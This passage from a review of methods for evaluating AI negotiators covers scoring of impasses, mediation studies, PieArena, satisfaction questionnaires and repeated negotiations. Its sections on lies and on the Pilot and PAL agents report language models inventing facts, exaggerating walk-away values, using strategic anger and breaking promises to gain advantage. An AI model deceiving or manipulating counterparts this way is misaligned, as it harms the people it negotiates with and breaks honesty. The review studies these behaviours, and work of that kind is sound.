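Surprise was too rare to test. The model's anger scores had a correlation of .58 with the raters' scores, which means they shared about a third of their variation, not that they agreed 58% of the time. With only 50 messages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .36 to .74. Hale and Gratch don't report how well the raters agreed with one another, and if people disagree about whether a message expresses fear, no model could match all of them. Still, the fear scores seem close to useless here, and the sadness scores are not much better.

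#### Effects on emotion

Hale and Gratch measured the sellers' negative emotion before and after each mediator message by adding the scores for anger, fear and sadness. The total fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with the AI mediator, but did not fall significantly with a human mediator or with no mediator. The difference between the three conditions was significant.

An argument may cool down after a heated moment even if nobody intervenes. To allow for this, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the points in unmediated disputes where it would have intervened, which makes the comparison with those disputes fairly convincing. The comparison with human mediators is less convincing because they chose their own moments to intervene, which may have been less heated.

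The model's weak scores for coding fear and sadness are a more serious problem. Anger was the only one of the three emotions it coded reasonably well, and when the researchers analyzed each emotion separately, the difference in anger between conditions was not quite significant (*p* = .07). The coding also measures the words sellers used, and a seller answering a mediator's practical question may write more calmly but still be just as angry.

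Positive emotion, which combined joy and compassion, rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but this change did not differ significantly from the changes in the other two conditions (*p* = .11).

#### Effects on the agreement

The AI mediator seemed to help more when the two sides had more to gain from trading concessions across issues, known as integrative potential. For each additional standard deviation of integrative potential, the joint outcome rose by 0.37 standard deviations more with the AI than with human mediators. This difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = .056). It was significant for the sellers' points (*p* = .04) but not for the buyers' (*p* = .16). Disputes that ended without agreement counted as zero, so these figures reflect both how often the two sides agreed and how good their agreements were.

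The mediators' messages suggest that the AI's possible advantage came from proposing trade-offs more often. It proposed one at 38% of its opportunities to intervene, compared with 7% for human mediators. In one message, it suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay for shipping, and that both sides update their reviews. In a typical message, a human mediator said only that both sides would have to compromise.

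Some of this gap may exist because the AI put more into each message. Its messages fitted an average of 3.1 categories in a scheme adapted from NegotiAct, compared with 1.1 for human messages. But a mediator who can see both sides' points ought to propose specific trades, and the human mediators rarely did. Paying or training them to look for trades would show whether they lacked the ability or just didn't try.

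The AI's effect on the failure rate is much less clear. Talks failed in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54.2% without a mediator and 58.0% with a human one. These differences were not statistically significant (*p* = .53), but the study was too small to rule out an important effect. Compared with a human mediator, the AI could plausibly have reduced the failure rate by as much as 30 percentage points or raised it by 8. A study would need about 340 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10.7 points, the gap observed between the AI and human mediators.

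## Scoring agreements and failures to agree

Hale and Gratch scored every failed dispute as zero when they compared mediators. Anyone who tests an AI negotiator must also decide how to score failed talks, and that choice can change which agent scores higher.

### What each score rewards

In the sofa dispute at the start, the customer mainly wants a refund, the owner mainly wants a bad review removed, and going to court is worth 25 points to each. A researcher can score an agreement by one side's points, the joint outcome or the pie share. Two other measures compare the agreement with the best ones the pair could have reached.

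Zhu and colleagues score agreements by the normalized total pie, *P*/*P*<sub>max</sub>, where *P* is the joint gain over the walk-away values and *P*<sub>max</sub> is the largest joint gain possible. The best sofa agreement creates a joint gain of 80 points. Splitting both issues evenly creates 50, so it scores 63%.

The other measure is the distance from the efficient frontier. On a graph with the customer's points on one axis and the owner's on the other, this is the straight-line distance from the agreement to the nearest efficient one. Splitting both issues gives each side 50 points. The nearest efficient agreement gives the customer 70 and the owner 60, so the distance is √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4.

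| Refund | Review | Owner's points | Joint outcome | Normalized total pie | Owner's pie share | Distance from frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Removed | 60 | 130 | 100% | 44% | 0 |
| Half | Removed | 80 | 115 | 81% | 85% | 0 |
| Full | Amended | 30 | 115 | 81% | 8% | 0 |
| Half | Amended | 50 | 100 | 63% | 50% | 22.4 |
| None | Stays up | 40 | 70 | 25% | 75% | 40.3 |

An agent's own points count everything it wins, whether it found a good trade or just pushed hard. The joint outcome and the normalized pie reward good trades, no matter who benefits. For example, an owner's agent could score 81% by giving a full refund in return for an amended review, even though that deal leaves the owner only 5 points better off than in court.

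A distance of zero means only that neither side could gain without the other losing. Even a full refund with the review left up is on the frontier, although it gives the owner nothing. Compared with going to court, that agreement gains the customer 75 points and loses the owner 25, so the pie is 50 and the shares are an absurd 150% and −50%. Zhu and colleagues left such deals out when they analyzed which behavior was associated with a larger share.

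The agent's own points and the normalized pie are probably the most useful pair of scores, because they show how much the agent won and how much possible joint value the two sides missed. But researchers still have to decide how to handle negotiations that end without agreement.

### Why completed agreements are not enough

Suppose agent A reaches an agreement in 95% of its talks and averages 55 points per agreement. Agent B reaches one in only 70% of its talks but averages 70 points per agreement. A researcher who scores only the agreements would conclude that B is better by 15 points.

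The average score over all talks is *qU* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is the agreement rate, *U* is the average score from an agreement and *b* is the value of an impasse.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over completed agreements | 55 | 70 |
| Average over all talks, impasse worth 23.3 points | 53.4 | 56.0 |
| Average over all talks, impasse worth zero | 52.3 | 49.0 |

B's lead shrinks to 2.6 points if an impasse is worth 23.3 points, as in KODIS. The two agents tie if an impasse is worth 13 points, and A leads by 3.3 if it is worth nothing. In a real dispute, an impasse could be worth less than zero to the shop, because the customer may complain to a regulator or tell friends. If it is worth −20 points, A averages 51.3 points and B averages 43.0.

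Scoring only completed agreements can also penalize an agent for settling difficult cases. Suppose two agents each face 80 calm buyers and 20 furious ones, and both agree with every calm buyer for 60 points. The first agent reaches no agreement with the furious buyers, while the second settles with each of them for 35 points. The first averages 60 points per agreement and the second only 55, although the second did at least as well with every buyer. If an impasse is worth 23.3 points, the averages over all buyers are 52.7 for the first agent and 55 for the second.

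In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), language models played both buyer and seller in price talks. Buyers playing a fearful character won an average price reduction of 17.4%, compared with 10.1% for those playing a happy one, but they closed a deal in only 3.5% of talks, compared with 28.9%. If these reductions are averages over completed deals and a failed talk counts as a reduction of zero, the average reduction across all talks was about 0.6% for the fearful buyers and about 2.9% for the happy ones.

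Tough bargaining can still produce a high average score when failures are rare. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), another experiment between models, Gemini 2.5 Pro took 72.6% of the available gain when it made a sale. It also had the lowest deal rate of any seller, at 91.7%. Counting its failures as zero lowers its average to about 67%, so a seller that closed every deal would still have to take two-thirds of the gain to match it.

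Researchers should publish the agreement rate separately from the average score in negotiations that reach agreement. A company can then combine the two using its own estimate of what a failed negotiation costs.

### Sensible walk-aways and real failures

About 18% of KODIS disputes ended in an impasse, compared with 3.5% of the negotiations in CaSiNo, where campsite neighbors divided food, water and firewood. Hale and colleagues see this as support for the theory that disputes fail more often than deal-making because people in disputes are angrier and more entrenched.

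The theory is plausible, but the two experiments differ in more than the grievance. Campers can divide their supplies package by package, while a KODIS review either stays up or comes down. The researchers also assigned the campers' goals, while the disputants chose their own. These differences could explain some of the gap. A cleaner test would keep the issues and points the same and vary only whether the parties have a grievance.

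An impasse rate also counts sensible decisions as failures. Suppose a KODIS buyer puts all 100 points on keeping their review up and the seller puts all 100 on having it removed. Any agreement gives one of them 100 points and the other nothing. The person who would get nothing does better by walking away and taking the 70-cent impasse payment.

Since KODIS has both people's points and their formal offers, researchers could check which of these situations each impasse fits:

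- **No acceptable agreement exists.** Walking away is correct, and a good agent would do it quickly.
- **An acceptable agreement exists, but the last offer was worth less than an impasse.** The person who refused made a sensible choice, but the pair failed to find a better deal.
- **Someone refused an offer worth more than an impasse.** That person gave up points, perhaps out of anger or principle, or because they hoped for a better offer.

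In the failed dispute described earlier, a buyer with average priorities would have been right to refuse the seller's 16-point offer. But if the seller's priorities were also average, many other agreements would have given both of them more points than walking away. The impasse would then be both a rational exit and a failure.

Agreements need a similar check, because an agent can raise its agreement rate by accepting bad deals. Liang and Xu ran supply-contract negotiations between language models, and 98.9% ended in agreement. But the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

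PieArena includes a scenario in which any agreement is a mistake. The buyer of a site insists on complete freedom to change its use, while the seller will sell only if its current use continues, so no price can satisfy both. Of the 232 models that Zhu and colleagues tried, 149 walked away in all six attempts, so more than a third made at least one error.

A good agreement may also take too long to reach. Liang and Xu found that their models' contracts captured 95.4% of the maximum surplus before accounting for delay. But the models took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and this delay reduced their surplus by 21% to 34% of the maximum surplus. This loss depends on the game's discount rates. Still, time matters to a customer waiting for a refund, so tests should report how long the talks took as well as what the parties agreed.

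### People against GPT-5 in PieArena

Zhu and colleagues built PieArena from exercises used in MBA negotiation courses. The two sides exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds.

| Scenario | What the parties negotiate | Who negotiated |
|---|---|---|
| Main Street | Price of a small property | Students with GPT-5 |
| Hire Talent | A job offer with seven issues | Students with GPT-5; different models with each other |
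| SnyderMed | A similar job offer | Pairs of students; two copies of the same model |
| IP License | Upfront payment for an invention, plus a bonus if regulators approve it | Different models with each other |
| Service Quote | Price of a contractor's work on a house | Different models with each other |
| Site Purchase | A site sale with no acceptable agreement | Two copies of the same model |

The human participants were students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. The AI agents came in a base version and a scaffolded version, which added modules for tracking the other side's preferences and planning each round.

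#### The property sale

In the property sale, the two sides divided a fixed gain of $200,000, so GPT-5's average share of 60.3% came to $120,551. The base agent took 58% and the scaffolded one 62%. Both did significantly better than the students, but the difference between the two agents wasn't significant.

These averages come from 68 sessions that all ended in a deal. Of the students' 89 sessions, 82 ended in agreement. If the average from the 68 sessions applies to all 82, counting the failures as zero lowers GPT-5's average gain to about $111,000 and the students' to $73,000. GPT-5 keeps its lead because an impasse leaves both sides with nothing. The failures would matter more in a comparison with human buyers, because a person who closed every deal could match GPT-5 by taking 55.5% of the gain instead of 60.3%.

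GPT-5 may also have gained from always being the buyer, and results from another scenario suggest how much a role can matter. To rank models that negotiated with one another, Zhu and colleagues estimated the average pie share of one side as

*μ* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ*<sub>1</sub> − *θ*<sub>2</sub> + *γx* + *φ*)</sup>)

Here *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> are the two models' skill levels, and *φ* is the advantage of the first model's role. The term *γx* adjusts for which model speaks first, where *x* is 1 if the first model does and −1 if the second does.

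The estimate of *φ* was 0.47 for base agents haggling over the contractor's price. At that value, two equally skilled models would split the gain about 62% to 38% because of their roles alone, averaged over both speaking orders. The property sale may not have this imbalance, but a role advantage of that size would be enough to explain GPT-5's 60.3%.

#### The job offer

The job offer is closer to a dispute over several issues, because the parties can trade a concession on one issue, such as salary, for a concession on another, such as the start date. In 40 sessions, the students took a 53.8% share and the scaffolded GPT-5 took 46.2%. This was not significantly different from an even split, but that doesn't mean the two were equally good.

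The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's share runs from about 37% to 55.5%, so the data are compatible with the students being much better negotiators in this exercise or with GPT-5 being somewhat better. According to the power analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.465 standard deviations, which in this exercise is a gap of about 14,000 points, or a split of roughly 64% to 36%. The study could easily have missed a smaller difference.

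To show equality, the researchers would have to choose a margin they consider negligible and show that the true difference falls inside it. If that margin were 5 percentage points either side of an even split, and results varied as much as they did here, they would need roughly 300 sessions.

Zhu and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about three times as likely if there was no systematic difference as if there was one. They call this moderate evidence for parity, but conclude only that they found no evidence of a medium or larger difference. That conclusion is fair, and more cautious than the claim in the paper's abstract that the agent "matches or exceeds this human baseline".

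#### Did people and GPT-5 create value together?

A pie share doesn't show whether the students and GPT-5 found good trades. In their appendix, Zhu and colleagues report an average joint gain of 51,070 points, of which the students received 28,388 and GPT-5 22,682. But they don't give the largest possible gain for this exercise, so we can't tell how good 51,070 points is. They also don't report any results for two people negotiating it, which we would need to tell whether replacing one person with GPT-5 raised or lowered the total.

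By these totals, the students gained 55.6% of all the points. The 53.8% figure is the average of their shares in each session, which counts every session equally no matter how many points were gained. The difference suggests that students tended to get larger shares when there were more points to divide.

The only direct comparison of joint gains comes from the SnyderMed job offer, in which the student pairs achieved 87% of the maximum joint gain. Among the base agents, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better, at 94% to 96%. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse.

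With scaffolding, no model did significantly worse than the students, and six models did significantly better than their own base versions. But these comparisons use averages that cover only completed deals. The next table uses the published results for four of those six models and counts negotiations without a completed deal as zero.

| Model | Deals in 20 attempts, base → scaffolded | Average pie, completed deals | Average pie, all attempts |
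|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 → 20 | 80% → 90% | 76% → 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 → 16 | 81% → 90% | 72% → 72% |
| Grok 3 | 19 → 15 | 85% → 96% | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 → 12 | 75% → 86% | 75% → 52% |

Claude Opus 4.5 improved with scaffolding by either measure, but Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have become worse overall, because Gemini lost eight deals out of 20. Some of those deals may have been lost to clerical errors rather than breakdowns in the talks, since a deal counted only if both sides submitted identical terms that met the scenario's rules. A company would still have no usable contract in those cases, so it would want to know how often they happen.

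#### Lies and reputation

PieArena also measures how honestly the models negotiated with one another. GPT-5 read each conversation along with both sides' private instructions and counted the false factual claims. Inventing a boss's orders or misstating one's walk-away value counted as a lie, while an ambitious offer or a vague remark about a tight budget did not. On 96 conversations that two people also scored, GPT-5's counts correlated with theirs at .755.

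A second model, GPT-5.2, rated each negotiator's reputation from 0 to 100 by averaging scores for integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. Its ratings had a correlation of .726 with those of the human annotators.

| Base agent | Lies per 100 messages | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 64.1 |
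| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 61.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro lied more than any other base agent but had the third-highest reputation. This is possible because the model that rated reputation was given only the conversation, not the private instructions that would have exposed many of the lies. The score therefore measures how trustworthy a negotiator seems before the other side has checked its claims, and a customer who later discovers a lie might rate the negotiator very differently.

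Zhu and colleagues then tested whether lies and reputation predicted pie share in 3,270 multi-issue deals between models. Telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a pie share 3.2 percentage points larger. A reputation 10 points better than the opponent's was associated with a share 2.3 percentage points smaller. They controlled for which models were negotiating, the scenario and the scaffolding.

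These links are small and don't prove that lying helps a negotiator. For example, a negotiator may seem cooperative because it is making concessions, so a smaller share could help cause a better reputation rather than result from it. The analysis also includes only deals that left both sides better off than walking away, so it misses any harm to the liar when a lie made the other side leave. No people took part, so the results don't show how lying affects a human customer's willingness to settle.

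### Similar totals from different bargaining

Even a score that covers every negotiation can miss important differences in how people and AI bargain. In the three-color version of the chip-trading experiment by Qian and colleagues, people and the best language models both captured about 60% of the greatest possible gain, but they made different kinds of proposals.

Each player started with 10 chips of every color. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value for every other color, between 10 cents and $1 per chip. The players took turns making nine proposals in total, and people received their gains as a cash bonus.

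Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents each and another at 90 cents. If the first sells the second all 10 blue chips for 10 green ones, the seller gains $3 and the buyer $4. If the price is only five green chips, the seller gains 50 cents and the buyer $6.50. The total gain is $7 either way, so the price doesn't affect the group's score.

To find the greatest possible gain, Qian and colleagues had a computer search for the allocation of chips that maximizes

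Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *v<sub>ig</sub>a<sub>ig</sub>*

where *v<sub>ig</sub>* is the value of color *g* to player *i*, and *a<sub>ig</sub>* is how many chips of that color the player ends up with. The total number of chips of each color had to stay the same, and nobody could end up worse off than they started. The computer knew everyone's private values, so this is a very demanding standard. Players who have to discover those values through bargaining are unlikely to reach 100%.

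The researchers also tested Bayesian agents, programs they designed specifically for this game. These agents started with every possible combination of private values, then ruled out any that contradicted an acceptance or refusal. They proposed the trades with the highest expected gain for themselves. Other players often refused, but the groups still captured 74% to 80% of the greatest possible gain across the versions of the game.

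A high refusal rate therefore doesn't always mean poor bargaining. A refusal in this game used up one turn, and the next player could make a new proposal. In an angry dispute, the same aggressive proposal could end the talks. The Bayesian agents also faced only copies of themselves, which judged each trade purely by its value to them. People who feel insulted might refuse even a profitable trade.

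Researchers should report how much an agent's proposals offer the other side and how often others accept them, to help predict what the agent will do outside its test group. GPT-4o's generous proposals and people's more even ones led to similar totals, but a company using GPT-4o as its seller could give away money unnecessarily.

Liang and Xu describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people playing retailers negotiated with language models playing their suppliers. The AI suppliers reproduced many patterns found between human negotiators, but they bargained stably only when the researchers told them the minimum profit to insist on, which is the supplier's walk-away value. A test of such an agent therefore partly measures how well someone has set this value. Researchers should report it and try several values, especially if the real company wouldn't know its minimum exactly.

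*Brave new procurement deals* reversed the roles, with people as suppliers and a ChatGPT-based chatbot as the buyer. A competitive version of the chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one, and negotiated faster, but suppliers were more satisfied with the collaborative version. Price and payment terms mainly measure how much value the buyer claimed. To compare how much value each version created, the researchers would also need to count what those terms cost the suppliers.

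### Finding value after the deal

The scores so far cover only the issues that the researcher chose. People may have other interests, so an agreement can score 100% of the possible pie and still leave both sides with something to gain. One way to find such gains is to ask the parties after they have agreed.

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, published in December 2026, Russell Yang and Julian Nyarko had pairs of Americans negotiate the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. In one group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after the pair had agreed, then proposed a revised deal. The revision replaced the original only if both people accepted it.

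Private information is safer to reveal after the parties have reached an initial deal. A buyer who needs the domain for an urgent product launch has good reason to hide the deadline during price negotiations, because the seller could demand more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can reveal the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. If the seller rejects the revised deal, the original still stands.

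Both people accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair both refused. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. GPT-4.1 mainly added terms about when and how the buyer would pay, who would handle the transfer, and what each side would guarantee. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements included any terms besides price, and many of those just restated the price or who would own the domain.

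This is good evidence that the first agreements left out things people wanted. People who received a proposal were more satisfied with their final agreement, but a researcher who looked only at the price would have concluded that almost nothing changed. The acceptance rate doesn't show how much value the new terms added, though, because the experiment assigned them no points. Some people may have accepted because the new terms seemed harmless, or because they trusted the AI to improve their bonus. The comparison group also had no interview after the deal, so the extra attention given to the other group may explain part of the difference in satisfaction.

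Earlier systems had much less success with this approach. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of Inspire, a web-based negotiation system, in which 163 pairs reached agreements that could have been improved for at least one side without hurting the other. Only 52 of those pairs entered the stage for improving their deal, and 21 improved it. Inspire suggested packages based on points people had entered before the talks, and pairs had to start bargaining again to adopt one. After the deal, GPT-4.1 asked people what they wanted and wrote the new terms itself, so accepting them took little effort.

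The same procedure could help test AI negotiators in the jersey dispute. The KODIS menu has no option for returning the jersey or deciding who pays for shipping, although both could matter to a real shop. After each agreement, a neutral AI could interview both sides, propose terms like these and ask each person how many points the revised deal was worth to them. If an AI had negotiated for an absent participant, that person could answer instead. A comparison group would have the same interviews but keep its original agreement, which would separate the value of the new terms from the effect of being asked. If people gained fewer points from revising deals made with an AI than from revising deals made with another person, the deals with the AI had probably left less value unclaimed.

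## Measuring satisfaction and the relationship

Points measure what each side won from an agreement, but not whether the two would deal with each other again. As soon as the talks end, researchers usually ask people how they feel. Their later behavior is better evidence, but few experiments have recorded it.

### The Subjective Value Inventory

The standard questionnaire is the Subjective Value Inventory, which Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) introduced in *What do people value when they negotiate?* They first asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what they had cared about in past negotiations. Experts then sorted the answers into groups, which led to a four-part questionnaire about feelings towards the outcome, the self, the process and the relationship. Each part has four questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

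To test the questionnaire, Curhan and colleagues had 104 business students negotiate a sale of recycling equipment. The last column shows how closely scores on each part correlated with the points a student earned.

| Part | Sample question | Correlation with own points |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | How satisfied are you with your own outcome? | .25 |
| Self | Did you lose face? | −.06 |
| Process | Did your counterpart listen to your concerns? | .16 |
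| Relationship | Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart? | .05 |

Only the first correlation, between points and satisfaction with the outcome, was statistically significant, and the two shared about 6% of their variation. The students were poor judges of how well they had done, probably because they couldn't know what the other side would have accepted. Satisfaction therefore can't replace points as a measure of what people gained.

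KODIS used a shorter version with eight questions, which takes less time but gives less precise scores. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is how consistently a questionnaire's questions measure the same thing. Halving the number of questions changes a reliability of *r* to about *r*/(2 − *r*). If KODIS kept two typical questions from each part, reliability would fall from .88 to .79 for the relationship and from .63 to .46 for the self. A self score that unreliable could easily cause a study to miss an AI's effect on people's pride.

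The full version's 16 questions also leave out whether the other side acknowledged wrongdoing, which is important in disputes. When people described their business negotiations, the few who mentioned wanting such an acknowledgment gave it an average importance of 6.6, second only to morality and ethics, though an average from so few people is uncertain. A study of the jersey dispute should add a question about it.

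### Does satisfaction predict later dealings?

Weeks after the equipment negotiation, the students rated their previous counterparts as possible teammates for another exercise. The instructor used the ratings to form teams, and the results counted toward grades. Students who had been one standard deviation more satisfied rated their counterpart 0.42 standard deviations higher. The points they had scored themselves made almost no difference (0.05).

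This is good evidence that feelings about a negotiation can last, but both sides' satisfaction and points together explained only 15% of the variation in ratings. Choosing a classmate as a teammate is also different from returning to a shop after a quarrel.

Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, studied people who negotiated twice. Those who were more satisfied after the first round earned more points in the second, both individually and as a pair, even after accounting for first-round points. Satisfaction also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again, while points did not.

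Satisfaction with one negotiation can also lead to excessive pride and worse performance in the next, according to a 2018 study by Becker and Curhan that Vaccaro and Curhan cite. These findings are compatible if satisfaction makes people both more cooperative and more complacent. A company might welcome complacent customers, so a customer's return doesn't prove that the first negotiation served the customer well.

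### Warmth in the MIT competition

If satisfaction matters, designers need to know which kind of agent produces it. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and negotiated only with one another. They completed 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, rental contracts and jobs.

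GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions emphasized warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and dominance (being firm and pressing for one's own needs). An agent could be high on both. After each negotiation, the agents completed the Subjective Value Inventory about their counterparts.

Warmer agents left their counterparts more satisfied, created more joint value and earned more for themselves, because they reached more agreements. In completed deals alone, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warmer agents earned fewer points in the multi-issue negotiations and did not create significantly more value. Dominant agents earned more when they reached a deal, but they reached deals less often.

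Warmth brings a negotiator more agreements but worse terms, so its advantage depends on what an impasse is worth. In the multi-issue negotiations, an impasse was worth 500 points out of a maximum of 3,500, so failing to agree was a poor result.

In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may stay at the table even if it is treated badly. For example, a customer with no other realistic way to recover the money may settle with a rude agent. The damage would then appear only in the customer's feelings or later behavior, not in the agreement rate.

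MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport, but also to use everything it learned by listening to extract as much value as possible. It did well on deals, value and counterpart satisfaction, which shows that a negotiator can have a warm manner without being generous.

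The competition didn't assign warmth at random, so warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. Contestants apparently didn't foresee the benefits of warmth, since they made their agents less warm and more dominant on average after seeing their first-round results.

### What the satisfaction scores validate

No person took part in the competition's negotiations, so its satisfaction scores came from language models. To check whether such scores resemble human ones, Vaccaro and colleagues used transcripts from an earlier study in which people had negotiated with people or AI and completed the inventory. A separate AI read each transcript and answered the same questions in the person's role, without seeing the person's answers. Across 228 cases, the two sets of scores correlated at .576.

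This means they shared about a third of their variation. If the cases were independent, the true correlation would probably be between .48 and .66. The AI was therefore much better than chance at picking out conversations that people had liked, which is useful for screening a large number of transcripts.

A correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction doesn't show that the predictions are at the right level. Suppose four customers rate their satisfaction at 3, 4, 5 and 6, and an AI predicts 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5. The correlation is 1, even though the AI's average is 1.25 points too high and its predictions are only half as far apart as the customers' ratings.

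It also doesn't show that the AI judge would detect a difference in how people rate human and AI negotiators. People might rate a conversation one point lower just because they knew their counterpart was a machine. A judge that ignored the counterpart's identity could still rank the conversations well within each group, but it would miss that one-point drop. Researchers should therefore compare the judge's average error for human counterparts with its average error for AI ones.

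Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the correlation reflects the person and the AI valuing a negotiation in similar ways, because both judged the same transcript and outcome. But an AI that judged only by whether the person got a good deal could also produce a substantial correlation. A stricter test would compare people who reached similar agreements and check whether the AI could still tell who was satisfied.

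The check also tested a different kind of rater, a separate AI without a contestant's instructions. Those instructions might have affected the competing agents' ratings. An agent told to be ruthless, for example, might judge a polite counterpart differently than an agent told to be kind would.

People and AI judges can react to the same change in opposite ways. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reports that making an AI more transparent raised language models' ratings of its warmth and adaptability, but lowered users' ratings of its expertise and ability to resolve conflict. A designer who relied on the models' ratings would have kept the change despite these lower ratings from users. The reputation scores in PieArena have a similar weakness, because they come from an AI judge rather than from people the agent might deal with.

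### Expectations and experience

Sondern, Arnhold and Hertel (2025), in *Employment Negotiations With an Algorithm?*, asked 291 people to imagine preparing to negotiate a job contract with a person, an AI with an avatar or an AI without one. Participants expected to trust an AI less than a person and to be less satisfied with the negotiation, and the avatar made no difference. The gap was smaller among people with strong digital skills and positive attitudes to technology.

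The study measured what people expected in imagined negotiations, so it can't show how they would have felt after real ones. It suggests that some applicants might avoid an AI negotiator or arrive suspicious of it.

Negotiating with a chatbot may be a better experience than people expect. At a 2025 conference of the Program on Negotiation, a group of universities that study dispute resolution, Michelle Vaccaro presented preliminary results from an experiment in which people negotiated with people or chatbots. People were more satisfied with chatbots that had no special personality than with human negotiators, but those chatbots won less for themselves (Program on Negotiation, 2025).

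Instructions to be warm increased people's satisfaction further and reduced the chatbot's gains. Instructions to be dominant had the opposite effect. When the researchers combined the two instructions, the chatbot did better on both measures than one without a special personality. This is the most relevant evidence on AI personality because the satisfaction ratings came from people, but the results were preliminary and Vaccaro planned larger samples.

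Warmth had the opposite effect on gains in the competition, where warm agents earned more. One possible reason is that people walked away less often than the competition's agents, so there were fewer deals for warmth to save. Those agents failed to agree in roughly a third of the final round's negotiations. Research with human negotiators is also divided. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one study in which warmth hurt economic results in price negotiations, and another in which positive emotion helped people close deals and win concessions.

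Low expectations could also inflate an AI's ratings. In the test of the inventory, overall satisfaction correlated at .73 with whether the negotiation had gone better or worse than expected. If people know they face an AI and expect it to be useless, an ordinary conversation may impress them. That advantage could disappear as they get used to such agents. Researchers should ask people about their expectations before the talks and how they feel afterwards.

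### Stronger tests of a relationship

A person can give an AI negotiator a high rating and still not want to deal with it again. Asking people about future dealings is therefore a better measure than a rating, and giving them a choice with real consequences is better than asking.

*For What It's Worth* gave 480 participants roles in a bargaining experiment. Those responding to offers could choose to face a person, a person with an AI adviser, or an AI acting for a person who stayed passive. Most chose a person, and they demanded more money to agree to a deal with the autonomous AI. This is stronger evidence of reluctance than a questionnaire would give, but it concerns people's willingness to bargain with the AI in the first place, not their willingness to return to it.

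In a study of the jersey dispute, each person could first argue with a human or an AI, then say how much of their next bonus they would give up to change counterparts. The researcher would draw a price at random and make the switch at that price if the person had offered at least that much. This would give people a reason to answer honestly, and the amounts would show how strongly they wanted to switch.

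#### Negotiating with the same agent three times

Repeated negotiations show whether goodwill or resentment affects what people do next. They were part of the human-agent league, an international contest for programs that negotiate with people. Johnathan Mell led the league from 2017 to 2021, using an online platform called IAGO.

In the 2020 contest, each agent negotiated three times in a row with the same person. Chawla and Lucas (2020) designed the winner, Pilot, to score well and make a good impression. Pilot encouraged people to reveal their preferences before it made an offer, and used friendly phrases such as "Let me help you out". Once it knew what the person wanted, it asked for a favor, which let it propose a deal that greatly benefited itself. When it returned the favor, it gave up three extra items.

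Pilot answered truthfully when asked about its preferences, but exaggerated its walk-away value by 50%. It showed only moderate emotion in the first two negotiations, then anger in the third whenever the person rejected an offer. Chawla and Lucas hoped this would get a better deal.

The timing made sense because Pilot would never negotiate with that person again. PAL had exploited a similar weakness in its test by breaking promises once it no longer needed its partner. A researcher could reduce this incentive by ending the series at random. If there is always an 80% chance of another negotiation, an average of four more will follow the current one, and the agent can't predict which will be the last. The person should also rate the agent after every negotiation, so that a good early impression doesn't hide a bad ending.

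The contest returned with language-based agents in HAN (2026), which asked entrants to build programs that negotiate with people using both formal offers and written messages. ANAC, the wider competition, expects to run the league again in 2027. The 2027 league would be a good place to require repeated negotiations with an unpredictable end.

#### Keeping the agreement and coming back

Goodwill also matters after the parties agree, because each may still have to carry out part of the agreement. In the jersey dispute, researchers could ask people who had agreed to apologize to write the apology two days later, and pay everyone the same whether or not they wrote it. If people kept 80% of such promises to human sellers but only 60% to an AI, an agreement with the AI would be worth less than its point total.

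The researcher could then contact everyone again after a month and offer them another negotiation with the same counterpart. The analysis has to include people who ignore the message. Suppose 200 people in each group receive it, and 160 of those who had a human counterpart reply, compared with 120 of those who had the AI. If half of those who reply agree to negotiate again, the rate among repliers is 50% in both groups, but the rate among everyone contacted is 40% for human counterparts and 30% for the AI.

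Some people will miss the message for unrelated reasons, such as leaving the research platform. Random assignment should make this about equally common in both groups, so a large difference in reply rates would be informative. Curhan and colleagues' test with students shows that a delay of weeks is practical, but nobody seems to have published a similar follow-up for disputes with a language model.

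### Who is the relationship with?

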